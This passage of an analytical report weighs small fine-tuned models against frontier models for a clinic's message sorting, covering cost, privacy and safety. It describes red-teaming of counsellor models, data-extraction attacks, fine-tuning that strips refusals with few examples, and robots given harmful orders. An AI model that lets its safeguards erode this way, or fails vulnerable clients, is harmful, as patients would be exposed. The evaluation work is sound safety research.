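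Guards with similar overall scores can also differ widely in how they treat harmless messages. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested six guards. On English prompts, their own 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 88.9, against 89.9 for Qwen3Guard of the same size. But their guard flagged only 7.2 per cent of a thousand harmless prompts that sound harmful, while Qwen3Guard flagged 82.2 per cent. Their company ran this test on its own product and included no frontier model, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of test alone.

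### Settled rules and new ones

Fine-tuned models do well when a platform has settled rules and plenty of past decisions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) summarises the SLM-Mod study, which used 150,000 Reddit comments. Fine-tuned models of under 15 billion parameters were on average 11.5 per cent more accurate than larger models given no examples. Their recall was 25.7 per cent higher, with a trade-off in precision. As at Bridgewater, the small models had learned from past decisions that the larger models were not given.

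Policies that a model first sees at run time are harder to apply. On such policies, the 4-billion-parameter guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) scored 88.2, just behind the 88.8 of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter test and included ten frontier models. Each model read a conversation and a policy, and had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually about six. Some policies were plain lists of rules. Others added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used an invented vocabulary so that a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

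Most small guard models can judge only one rule at a time, so the team also ran the test that way. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which each model named exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | Plain rules | With exceptions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
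| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard, 8 billion, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The guard models are closest to GPT-5.5 on plain rules and fall well behind when rules interact. Splitting up the policy makes gpt-oss-safeguard-20b much better at handling exceptions, but requires many more model calls. GPT-5.5 is hardly reliable either. It refused to judge 7.9 per cent of the conversations in the whole-policy test, and the scores exclude them. The comparison may favour frontier models somewhat, because earlier GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote the policies and voted on the correct labels. However, human experts agreed with over 90 per cent of the labels they checked.

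### Other languages and dialects

A guard model that works in English may not work in other languages. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test, Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 fell from an F1 of 75.8 on English prompts to 56.3 across French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, fell only from 89.9 to 88.3, so small size did not cause Llama Guard 4's drop. All six languages are widely spoken, and much of the test material is translated from English. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a guard would work for a patient who writes in Somali, or who switches between two languages in one message.

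Dialect can also affect screening results. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* cites an audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in Standard American English. A screening model with that bias would wrongly silence some groups more than others, and an average false-alarm rate would hide the difference.

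### Security monitoring

A security monitor assigns a label or priority to records of activity, such as commands, web addresses or logs of network connections. The worst error is to mark a real intrusion as routine, but false alarms can have the same result by burying the real alert. At a billion events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce a million false alerts.

In security monitoring, the main reason to use small models is volume. *Small world*, an article by the security company Sophos, explains that the industry's models often process billions of events a day, and that some have to run on a customer's own computer or firewall. Large language models need too much memory and hardware for that. Much of the work is classification, so Sophos uses large models to label training data for small ones. In one project, it fine-tuned the language model T5 Large to sort websites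 into categories, then trained much smaller networks on the labels it produced. The smallest had about 3 million parameters, roughly 238 times fewer than T5 Large, and its performance approached T5 Large's. Because T5 Large was never a frontier model, the result is evidence about distillation more than about replacing frontier models.

Explaining an incident is harder than labelling an event. Stratosphere, the security laboratory behind the intrusion-detection program Slips, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the events in an incident, explain the likely cause and assess the risk. Stratosphere's *Risk Fine-Tuned Model* (2026) compares it with other models on 67 incidents. Another language model, Qwen3.5, scored the explanation of the cause and the risk assessment out of 30 points each.

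| Model | Cause | Risk | Total | Incidents ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.33 | 11.99 | 27.32 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.31 | 11.63 | 26.94 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, 1.5 billion | 15.58 | 10.27 | 25.85 | 25 |
| Same Qwen model before fine-tuning | 9.15 | 8.79 | 17.94 | 2 |

The fine-tuned model ranked first almost as often as GPT-4o, and Stratosphere describes the two as nearly tied. That is impressive for a model small enough to run on a laptop. But its average total was lower than even GPT-4o mini's, which suggests that when it lost, it lost by a wide margin. Its weakness was the risk score, which an analyst would use to decide what to look at first.

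The test is also small, and it is rather dated because frontier models have improved greatly since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Only five of the incidents are labeled as normal traffic, far too few to estimate how often the model would raise a false alarm. The judge belongs to the same family as the fine-tuned model, which could have biased its verdicts toward that model. The breakdowns by type and size cover only 52 incidents, and these include all 25 of the fine-tuned model's wins, so it apparently won none of the other 15.

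### Matching a model that fails

In counselling, as in spotting hazards in patients' messages, a small model can match a large general one when neither should be used for the job. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models as mental-health counsellors. A language model played a client for up to ten turns and tried to elicit a particular kind of harm, such as blaming the client or making the client dependent on the counsellor. If the attempt did not succeed, the program revised its approach, up to five times. A judge model rated the harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a failure by the counsellor.

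The models failed in 91 to 99.7 per cent of the tests. Many failures were subtle. In one example at the lowest level that counted as a failure, the client plays down the danger of an overdose, and the counsellor asks why the client feels that way without correcting the claim. Refusing did little to prevent failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, 86 per cent, but still failed 97 per cent of the time.

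The simulated clients were trying to cause a failure and had several attempts, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. On the first attempt alone, failure rates ranged from 53 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o mini also played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results, although Lee and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators. They left out the largest frontier models, which may do better, because of the cost.

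Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, failed 92.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both failed 97.0 per cent of the time. A counselling service that replaced either of those models with Llama would do no worse on this test, but it would still fail about nine times in ten under pressure.

### What separates the successes from the failures

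Training a model on the exact decision it will make seems to matter more than training it on the field. The models that ranked patient messages were trained to compare such messages, and the Reddit moderation models were trained on real moderation decisions. UltraMedical was trained on medicine broadly, then tested on a kind of question that was not in its training. The Slips model shows the same effect within a single system. Fine-tuning added 6.4 points to its cause score but only 1.5 to its risk score, and Stratosphere attributes the difference to better and more consistent training examples of causes.

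Changing inputs are a particular problem in security because attackers have good reason to send inputs the model has not seen. Sophos had GPT-4 generate fake Facebook login pages for a set of invented online shops. The company's working classifier gave them a score of 0.0003, meaning almost certainly harmless. After further training that included the fake page from one shop, it scored the pages from five of the other six at about 0.82 and the last at 0.50. Its accuracy on 2.9 million real web pages also rose slightly, from 97.70 to 97.87 per cent. Retraining the classifier was easy, but somebody had to find the new kind of page first. A frontier model might recognise more new tricks without retraining, though the company did not test that.

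Jobs that need several correct judgements in a row are harder for every model. On one of the *Sage-Med* team's tests, which follows patients from assessment to follow-up, Sage-Med-Preview answered 84.8 per cent of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 47.5 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older hosted model, scored 83.2 and 41.2 per cent. The clinic's sorter makes one judgement per message, which is much easier to get right and to check. If the clinic later used the same model to follow a patient's problem across a week of messages, its accuracy on single messages would be a poor guide to its performance.

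## Cost, response time and privacy

Even if a small model sorts the inbox as well as a frontier model, its benefits must justify the work of building it. Supporters usually cite lower running costs, faster answers and better privacy. For a clinic of this size, privacy is the strongest of these reasons, and cost is a weak one.

### The break-even point

The replacement pays for itself after N requests:

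N = F / (c_f − c_s)

F is the fixed cost of the replacement, and c_f and c_s are the costs per request of the frontier model and the small model. If c_s is at least as high as c_f, the replacement never pays for itself.

The fixed cost covers labels, training, and any safety testing beyond what the clinic would have to do for a hosted model, including repeat tests after each update to the model or the software around it.

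Training is the cheap part. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* puts the one-time cost of generating data and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at $50 to $80 in its 2026 estimate. Labels cost far more. Suppose two nurses each spend a minute on 10,000 old messages, chosen to include plenty of urgent ones. At $60 an hour, that comes to $20,000. If engineering and extra safety tests cost another $20,000, F is about $40,000. (These figures are illustrative, like the rest of the clinic example.)

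The clinic's prompts average 800 tokens, including instructions, and each answer is 100 tokens, enough for a label and a short reason. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's model of that name at the same prices, and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at half as much. A third option is a cheap hosted general model such as GPT-6 Luna, for which OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50.

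The table's figures for the small model are based on one rented A100, a data-centre graphics card, running day and night. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $3.07 an hour.

| Option | Cents per message | Dollars per day | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.04 | 208 | 75,900 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.52 | 104 | 38,000 |
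| Small model on a rented A100 | 0.37 | 74 | 26,900 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.013 | 2.60 | 950 |

The small model breaks even against Astra after about 6 million messages, or 300 days, and against Gemini 4 Carbon after 26 million messages, or 3.6 years. It never breaks even against Luna, because the rented card alone costs 28 times as much as Luna's whole bill.

The saving over Astra is also fragile, at about $49,000 a year before any repeat tests. Two rounds of extra tests at $10,000 each would reduce it to $29,000, and buying a backup card as well would leave about $2,000. Price cuts by the hosts further weaken the case for the small model. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and at those prices the small model would have broken even in 215 days.

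However, Astra always reasons before it answers, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), and customers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. If it wrote 500 of them per message, the clinic's daily bill would rise from $208 to $608. Google also bills thinking tokens as output. OpenAI's 30 per cent discount on background requests is little help here, because those requests have a two-hour completion window and a message about chest pain can't wait that long.

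Luna is cheap enough that the clinic should at least test it. But the clinic could not train it on the nurses' labels, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. The clinic would have to put the nurses' standards into written instructions instead, an approach that left a large gap at Bridgewater.

All of these bills are small compared with the cost of the nurses' time. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point gives nurses 198 more messages to read each day. At a minute each, that costs $198, almost as much as the entire Astra bill. A clinic that picks the cheapest model and accepts slightly more false alarms could easily lose money, even without counting the patients the model misses.

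### Idle hardware

The small model's cost per message is high because the card has so little to do. Twenty thousand messages a day is one every four seconds or so, and the clinic pays for the hours in between. The cost per million tokens on rented hardware is

C = 1,000,000 × P / (3,600 × T)

where P is the hourly price and T is the number of tokens per second the card actually produces. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, uses this formula to criticise public cost calculators, most of which let the user assume a busy card. Running Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, on two newer cards cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. The clinic averages less than a quarter of Patil's lowest load. It would pay about $37 per million output tokens, close to Astra's price of $40, although Astra charges for input as well.

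This is why many published savings don't transfer to other deployments. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* reports a 65-fold fall in cost per token and break-even within 500 conversations, but only a GPU that is busy most of the time could deliver that ratio. Such savings are real at large volumes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that serving a large conversational assistant would cost roughly $6 million a year through a proprietary service and $200,000 on the operator's own machines. The first figure uses list prices and the second leaves out engineers' pay, but labour would hardly close a thirtyfold gap. The Bridgewater model's nearly fourteenfold advantage is a ratio per task, so it also depends on volume.

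Olympio and colleagues are more pessimistic. They calculate that, against a hosted price of $0.60 per million tokens, a rented A100 would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even, and they put its capacity at only 288 million. The clinic, with 540 million tokens a month, would then need two cards. But this capacity figure seems inconsistent with their own speed measurements, in which the card could serve 200 users at once at more than 20 tokens a second each. That is over 7 billion tokens a month, even at 70 per cent use. At that rate, one card is ample for the clinic, and a much busier organisation could well break even.

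The clinic's rented card would have to sort about 567,000 messages a day to match Luna's price. Buying hardware would lower the cost, but not enough. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) prices an A100 at $15,000. Spread over three years, that is 0.07 cents a message, still five times Luna's price, before electricity or the rest of the server. Consumer cards cost even less, but they also take a long time to pay for themselves at low volume. In an example from *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a card takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even at a million tokens a day. By the same arithmetic, it would take 16 months at the clinic's 18 million tokens a day.

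A better option for the clinic is a plain classifier like RoBERTa, which did about as well as small language models at labeling relations. It can run on the CPU of a server the clinic already owns, which removes most of the hardware cost, but it can't write a reason for its label.

In a system with several steps, the savings also depend on which step the small model takes over. In the home-automation study, Kasnesis and colleagues found that the step that chooses devices and commands accounted for about 81 per cent of the bill for both hosted models they costed. Its prompt lists every device in the building and runs to more than 20,000 tokens. The two labelling steps, where small models did as well as Claude Sonnet 5, together made up 1 per cent of the bill, so handing only those steps to a small model would save almost nothing. If a system passes hard cases to a frontier model, the cost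 of those calls also raises c_s.

### Response time

The time a user waits is the sum of network delay, queueing, reading the prompt and writing the answer:

t = t_network + t_queue + n_in / r_in + n_out / r_out

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and r_in and r_out are the speeds at which the model processes input tokens and generates output tokens. Running a model locally removes most of the network delay, but it doesn't reduce the other terms and may increase them, because a hosted service usually has more and faster hardware.

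Queueing matters most under heavy load. Olympio and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one A100. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users, 12 seconds with 500, and nearly 19 seconds with 1,000. The clinic's ordinary traffic is far lighter, but a program that submitted a weekend's backlog at once could put an urgent message behind thousands of others. Some requests can also wait much longer than the median. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the median wait stayed below a second, but the slowest 1 per cent of requests took 6 to 9 seconds to start.

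A model reads the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel but writes an answer one token at a time. To write each token, the processor normally has to fetch all the weights it uses from memory. This sets an upper limit on writing speed for a single request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 2 gigabytes. On a device whose memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 60 / 2 = 30 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer takes at least 3.3 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the limit falls to 7.5 tokens a second and the same answer takes at least 13 seconds. Memory speed sets these limits, so a faster processor alone would not raise them.

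The limit explains why quantisation speeds models up as well as shrinking them, and it explains much of the cost of idle hardware. A busy server writes a token for many users each time it fetches the weights, while a phone serves one person and fetches them for every token. Some models can draft several tokens per fetch, a method called multi-token prediction, which reduces the bytes read per token and so raises the limit. Kasnesis and colleagues used it in their small 4-bit models.

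An A100's memory delivers roughly 1,900 gigabytes a second, which would allow about 120 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but Olympio and colleagues measured 64 with five users. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), the software developer Calvin French-Owen reports regularly seeing about 100 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier version of the cheap hosted model. For a 100-token answer, the hosted model could easily finish first, even with a few tenths of a second lost on the network.

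A small model running locally can respond sooner than a remote frontier model when the answer is a single label, even if it is slower on longer answers. At 30 tokens a second, it writes a one-token label in a thirtieth of a second, while a network delay of a few tenths of a second would be the largest part of the wait for a remote model. The difference matters for a firewall checking web addresses or a robot deciding whether to stop, but not for a message that a nurse will open ten minutes later.

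### Phones and work without a connection

Memory is the tightest limit on a phone. *Mobile AI is different* (Separate Concerns, 2026), by a developer of on-device models, warns that an app on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory can reliably use only about 2. If it takes much more, the operating system may shut it down. The weights of the 4-billion-parameter model in the example would fill those 2 gigabytes, leaving no memory for the message it is reading. A model of about 2 billion parameters is more realistic. The usable range is narrow, because fine-tuned models below 1 billion parameters had little or no advantage over frontier models at naming relations.

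Users also have to download the model, and many will give up if the file is too large. The phone may then need over a minute to prepare a large model for its particular chips. Apple lets developers use the models already on its devices (Mitchell, 2026, *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*). This avoids the download, but developers who rely on Apple's model have to retest their apps whenever Apple changes it.

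Newer phones will not necessarily ease the problem. Memory has become so expensive that phones are getting less of it, according to Separate Concerns. Google's Pixel 11 Pro, for example, has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. A clinic whose patients have low incomes should assume that many of them own old phones. It needs a way to serve those patients without an on-device model.

An ambulance crew in a valley without signal, a ship's medic and a rescue robot in a collapsed building must all use a model that works offline. Hosted services can also go down, and providers can withdraw models. Anthropic's product page for Fable records a period when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5. For offline work, the small model should be compared with having no model, which is a much lower standard than matching a frontier model. A confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer, so the small model still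 has to do more good than harm.

### Where a patient's message goes

An on-device model can sort a patient's message without sending it anywhere. But the clinic's patients are writing to the clinic, so their messages will leave the phone anyway. On-device sorting keeps private only what they type and decide not to send. It could still be useful for telling someone to call an ambulance before the message reaches any inbox.

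With an on-premises model, the message goes to the clinic's inbox, as it would anyway, and then to a server in the same building, so no new company sees it. But the sorter creates new copies in its logs, backups and training set. A small clinic may also secure its server less well than a large host secures a data centre, and local processing does not protect against a stolen disk or an administrator's reused password.

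With a hosted model, the clinic encrypts the message before sending it over the internet. The host decrypts it, usually runs safety checks on it, passes it to the model and returns the answer. The host may then keep a copy. By default, Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a profile of the model. Google does not use paying customers' content to improve its products, but it does use content from its free tier. A nurse who pastes a message into a free account therefore exposes the patient much more than the clinic's paid service would.

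Under a no-retention contract, the host agrees not to store the clinic's messages. Eligible OpenAI customers can apply for one, and for eligible services the company will also sign the agreement that American health-privacy law requires of such suppliers. Anthropic plans an arrangement in which its automated safety monitoring runs on prompts stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without retention. These contracts remove the largest target for a thief or a court order. However, the host still handles the readable message while the model processes it, and the clinic has to trust the host not to keep a copy.

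Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. A special processor encrypts the data in its working memory so that the host's administrators cannot read it, and produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The clinic's system checks this record before sending anything. The clinic must still trust the chip's maker, and trust that the loaded software does not copy the message elsewhere. To use a frontier model this way, the clinic also needs a host that offers it on such hardware. A clinic with its own small model can rent a confidential machine and load the model itself.

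A no-retention contract probably gives an ordinary clinic most of the privacy benefit of a local model. The case for a local model is stronger when even brief exposure would be serious, as with messages to a domestic-violence service, or when the law or a hospital's rules forbid sending the data out. A clinic that moves in-house also loses the safeguards that the host runs around its model.

### What the model remembers

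Fine-tuning adds a privacy risk because a model can memorise its training records and repeat them. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of each example. If a phone number appears in several examples, the model may memorise it, and someone who types the words that came before it may get the number back, which researchers call extraction. In a related attack, membership inference, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If an addiction clinic trained a model on its patient records, confirming that a person's record was included would reveal that they had been a patient there.

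*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) identifies a risk even from personal details that appear only in the training inputs, never in the answers the model learns to give. This risk applies to the clinic's sorter, which only learns to produce labels. The sorter can't output those details while it is limited to two labels, but anyone who copies its weights can remove that limit and ask for anything. The clinic therefore has to guard the weights as carefully as the patient records.

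The amount a model leaks varies a good deal. In that study, fine-tuning increased leakage of every type of identifier in a synthetic dataset. In the same researchers' test on a small set of pathology reports, total leakage fell, largely because the fine-tuned model produced fewer postcodes and other highly structured details, but leakage of names, the most sensitive type, rose.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that smaller models generally leaked less personal information as a result of fine-tuning. Leakage also differed between model families of similar size, with Llama leaking more birth dates and Qwen more cities. A Gemini model fine-tuned through Google's hosted service leaked as well, so hosted fine-tuning does not avoid the problem.

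*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that details that recur in the fine-tuning data are more likely to leak, and that average scores can hide leakage concentrated in a few records. At the clinic, the patients who write most often, many of them chronically ill, would be most exposed. This is another reason to remove duplicates, and the clinic should also limit how many messages each patient contributes to the data.

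### Personal data and refusals

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a paper by Choudhari and Singh presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, links personal data in the training set to fewer refusals. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages from a booking company. They trained one version of each model with personal data removed and another with it left in. A further version kept the personal data but swapped the speakers' roles. They then gave the models harmful requests from a standard test and philosophical questions unrelated to bookings.

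The original models gave a strong refusal to 42.6 per cent of the harmful requests on average, but after fine-tuning the rate fell to single digits. Models trained on data containing personal details were the worst affected, and more than 10 per cent of their responses were both harmful and leaked personal data. The models also leaked identifiers when answering the philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

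Choudhari and Singh conclude that thorough removal of personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. The leakage results strongly support this, since a model can't repeat a booking reference it never saw. The evidence is weaker for refusals, because training on ordinary support messages reduced them even without personal data. Even before fine-tuning, the models refused well under half of the requests. A clinic that removes every name from its training messages should still expect to retest refusals before letting the model draft replies.

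A fine-tuned model can also mishandle the current patient's information. Goel, Emde and colleagues found in *Privacy Collapse* that seemingly harmless fine-tuning could make models share user information inappropriately with other programs or carry it from one context into another. This happened in six models, which still scored well on standard tests of safety and usefulness. Removing identifiers from the training set would not necessarily prevent it, because some of the training patterns that caused it were emotional conversation and code that prints its internal variables.

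General models also memorise text during pretraining, and fine-tuning does not remove it. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how much pretraining data LLaMA-2 models leaked, and sometimes increased it. For the clinic, leaking this data matters less than leaking its own patients' records.

### Removing identifiers

The simplest protection is to delete or replace names, addresses and numbers before training, and software can do most of this. OpenAI's *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a model that found 98 per cent of the personal details in a standard test set, and 94 per cent of what it marked was correct. It scored higher after OpenAI corrected errors in the test set's labels. On a test of passwords and similar secrets, it found 96.5 per cent, but a quarter of what it marked was not a secret.

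If the clinic's 10,000 training messages contain 20,000 identifiers and the filter catches 98 per cent of them, about 400 would remain. The clinic's messages may also be harder to filter than a public test, with misspelt names and local abbreviations. OpenAI found that fine-tuning the filter on even a small part of a new dataset improved it greatly, so the clinic could have staff mark up a few hundred messages for fine-tuning and a few hundred more to measure what the filter misses.

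Even removing every name and other direct identifier leaves some people recognisable. A message about a rare disease, a recent car crash and twins at the village school identifies its sender without naming anyone. Removal can also delete facts the model needs. A fever is much more dangerous in a three-week-old than in a three-year-old, so the clinic should replace the date of birth with the patient's age.

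*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* also tests ways to reduce memorisation after training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case the one without the personal detail, was the most reliable for names and addresses. This is a useful backup, but keeping a detail out of the training data is easier than removing it from the weights.

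### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, the method is almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not the training data includes a patient's message. Someone who studies the model can therefore learn very little about whether the message was included or what it contained.

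At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds up the changes and mixes in random noise before updating the model. The noise hides the effect of any single message, but the model can still learn a pattern that hundreds of messages share.

The blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends combining differentially private training with low-rank LoRA and an ε of about 4 to 8, for those who can accept a modest loss of quality. With fewer parameters to train, the same protection requires less noise. This advice comes from practitioners, not from a test on clinical messages, and the formal guarantee at those settings is loose, since the factor e^ε is about 55 at ε = 4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Models usually leak far less than the formula allows, but the clinic could not promise its patients much based on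 the formula alone.

The guarantee also applies to each record separately, and a patient may have sent many messages. If ten messages come from the same person, ε for that person is ten times as large. The clinic can avoid this by treating all of a patient's messages as one record, which requires adding more noise.

The loss of accuracy is likely to be greatest for unusual emergencies, where mistakes are most harmful. Such an emergency might appear in only three or four of the training messages, and a method designed to hide the influence of single messages will tend to hide the influence of those few as well. The clinic should therefore measure sensitivity with and without the noise before adopting the method.

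For a classifier that stays on the clinic's premises and outputs one of a few labels, removing identifiers from the training data and restricting access to the weights is probably enough. A model that drafts replies needs a direct test for leaks of patient data. The clinic can add messages from invented patients to the training data, each with a made-up name and phone number, and then try to make the trained model reveal those details. It should include some of these messages once and others many times, and write them like real ones, because a test with badly chosen records can miss leaks.

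## What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour. After training on ordinary medical, legal or programming examples, models often refuse fewer dangerous requests than before, sometimes far fewer. Others hardly change, a few become safer, and part of the measured decline in safety comes from faulty measurement. The clinic can't assume its fine-tuned model is safe because the base model tested well or because the training messages were harmless.

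Researchers call a change of this kind safety drift. They usually measure it by sending the same harmful requests to the base model and the fine-tuned one, and having another model, the judge, classify the answers. If R is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, then

drift = R(fine-tuned) − R(base)

A negative number means the model refuses less after fine-tuning. Other studies count harmful answers instead. The two measures can differ because a model can respond safely to a dangerous question without refusing it, for example by answering a question about overdoses with a poison helpline's phone number.

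### From one hosted model to a hundred open ones

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main hosted models. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 to train on, were enough to undo its refusals, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened the model's refusals, though nobody had put harmful examples in it. This result is more troubling for honest customers because it didn't depend on deliberate misuse. The fine-tuned models still wrote high-quality answers to harmful requests, so the training had not made them incoherent.

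Alpaca was only a stand-in for a real customer's data, because it teaches a model to follow instructions of every kind, while the clinic's labelled messages teach it one job. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones, fine-tuned versions made under controlled conditions, and the base models. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and the same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

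### Four models and five kinds of data

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the model and the data. The team used LoRA to fine-tune four safety-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with one pass through the data. The data covered maths, code and general instructions, plus medicine and law for the two Llama models. The team then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows this average before fine-tuning, in per cent, and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

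| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

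Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused harmful requests less often than before, and the average fall was about 23 percentage points. Training on code cut Llama 3.2's refusal rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent but left Qwen3's almost unchanged, so the subject of the training data does not reliably predict how far refusals will fall. Choosing a narrow subject does not prevent the fall either, since code is about as narrow as maths but reduced refusals far more in three of the four models.

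In a case closer to the clinic's, the same team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. A clinic that checked only the exam score would not have noticed the drop. If the clinic's model drafted replies and received 100 dangerous requests a month (an illustrative figure), all as easy to recognise as HarmBench's, then at these rates it would have failed to refuse 13 of them before fine-tuning and 42 or 43 afterwards.

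Each entry in the grid comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise. The averages also hide large differences between tests. After medical training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 per cent of those in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A clinic that used only HarmBench would probably have approved the model.

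### Medical models as hospital robots

Refusal matters more when the model controls a machine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of the robot, a list of 11 skills, and a map of a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. It then received one of 270 harmful orders, such as giving a patient medication labelled for someone else or ignoring an emergency alarm, and had to choose an action or refuse. The orders covered nine kinds of harm, with 30 orders for each.

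GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate, the share of responses that broke at least one principle, was 23.7 per cent for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for the 46 open ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent.

Among the open models, larger and newer ones did better. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a line to 45 of them:

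V = 0.692 − 0.105 s − 0.130 t

Here V is the violation rate, s is the logarithm of the model's size and t is its release date, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted violation rate is 93 per cent for a model one standard deviation smaller and older than average, and still 46 per cent for a model one standard deviation larger and newer. Large size does not guarantee a low rate, since Llama models had high rates even at 70 billion parameters. Proprietary models tended to do better than open ones at every release date, so age does not explain the gap between them.

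To isolate the effect of medical training, the researchers compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma was less safe than the model it came from, and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

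With only 14 pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate average effect. But the choice of base model seems to matter most on this test, so an organisation replacing a proprietary model with an open medical one should probably worry more about the 49-point gap between the two medians than about the medical training.

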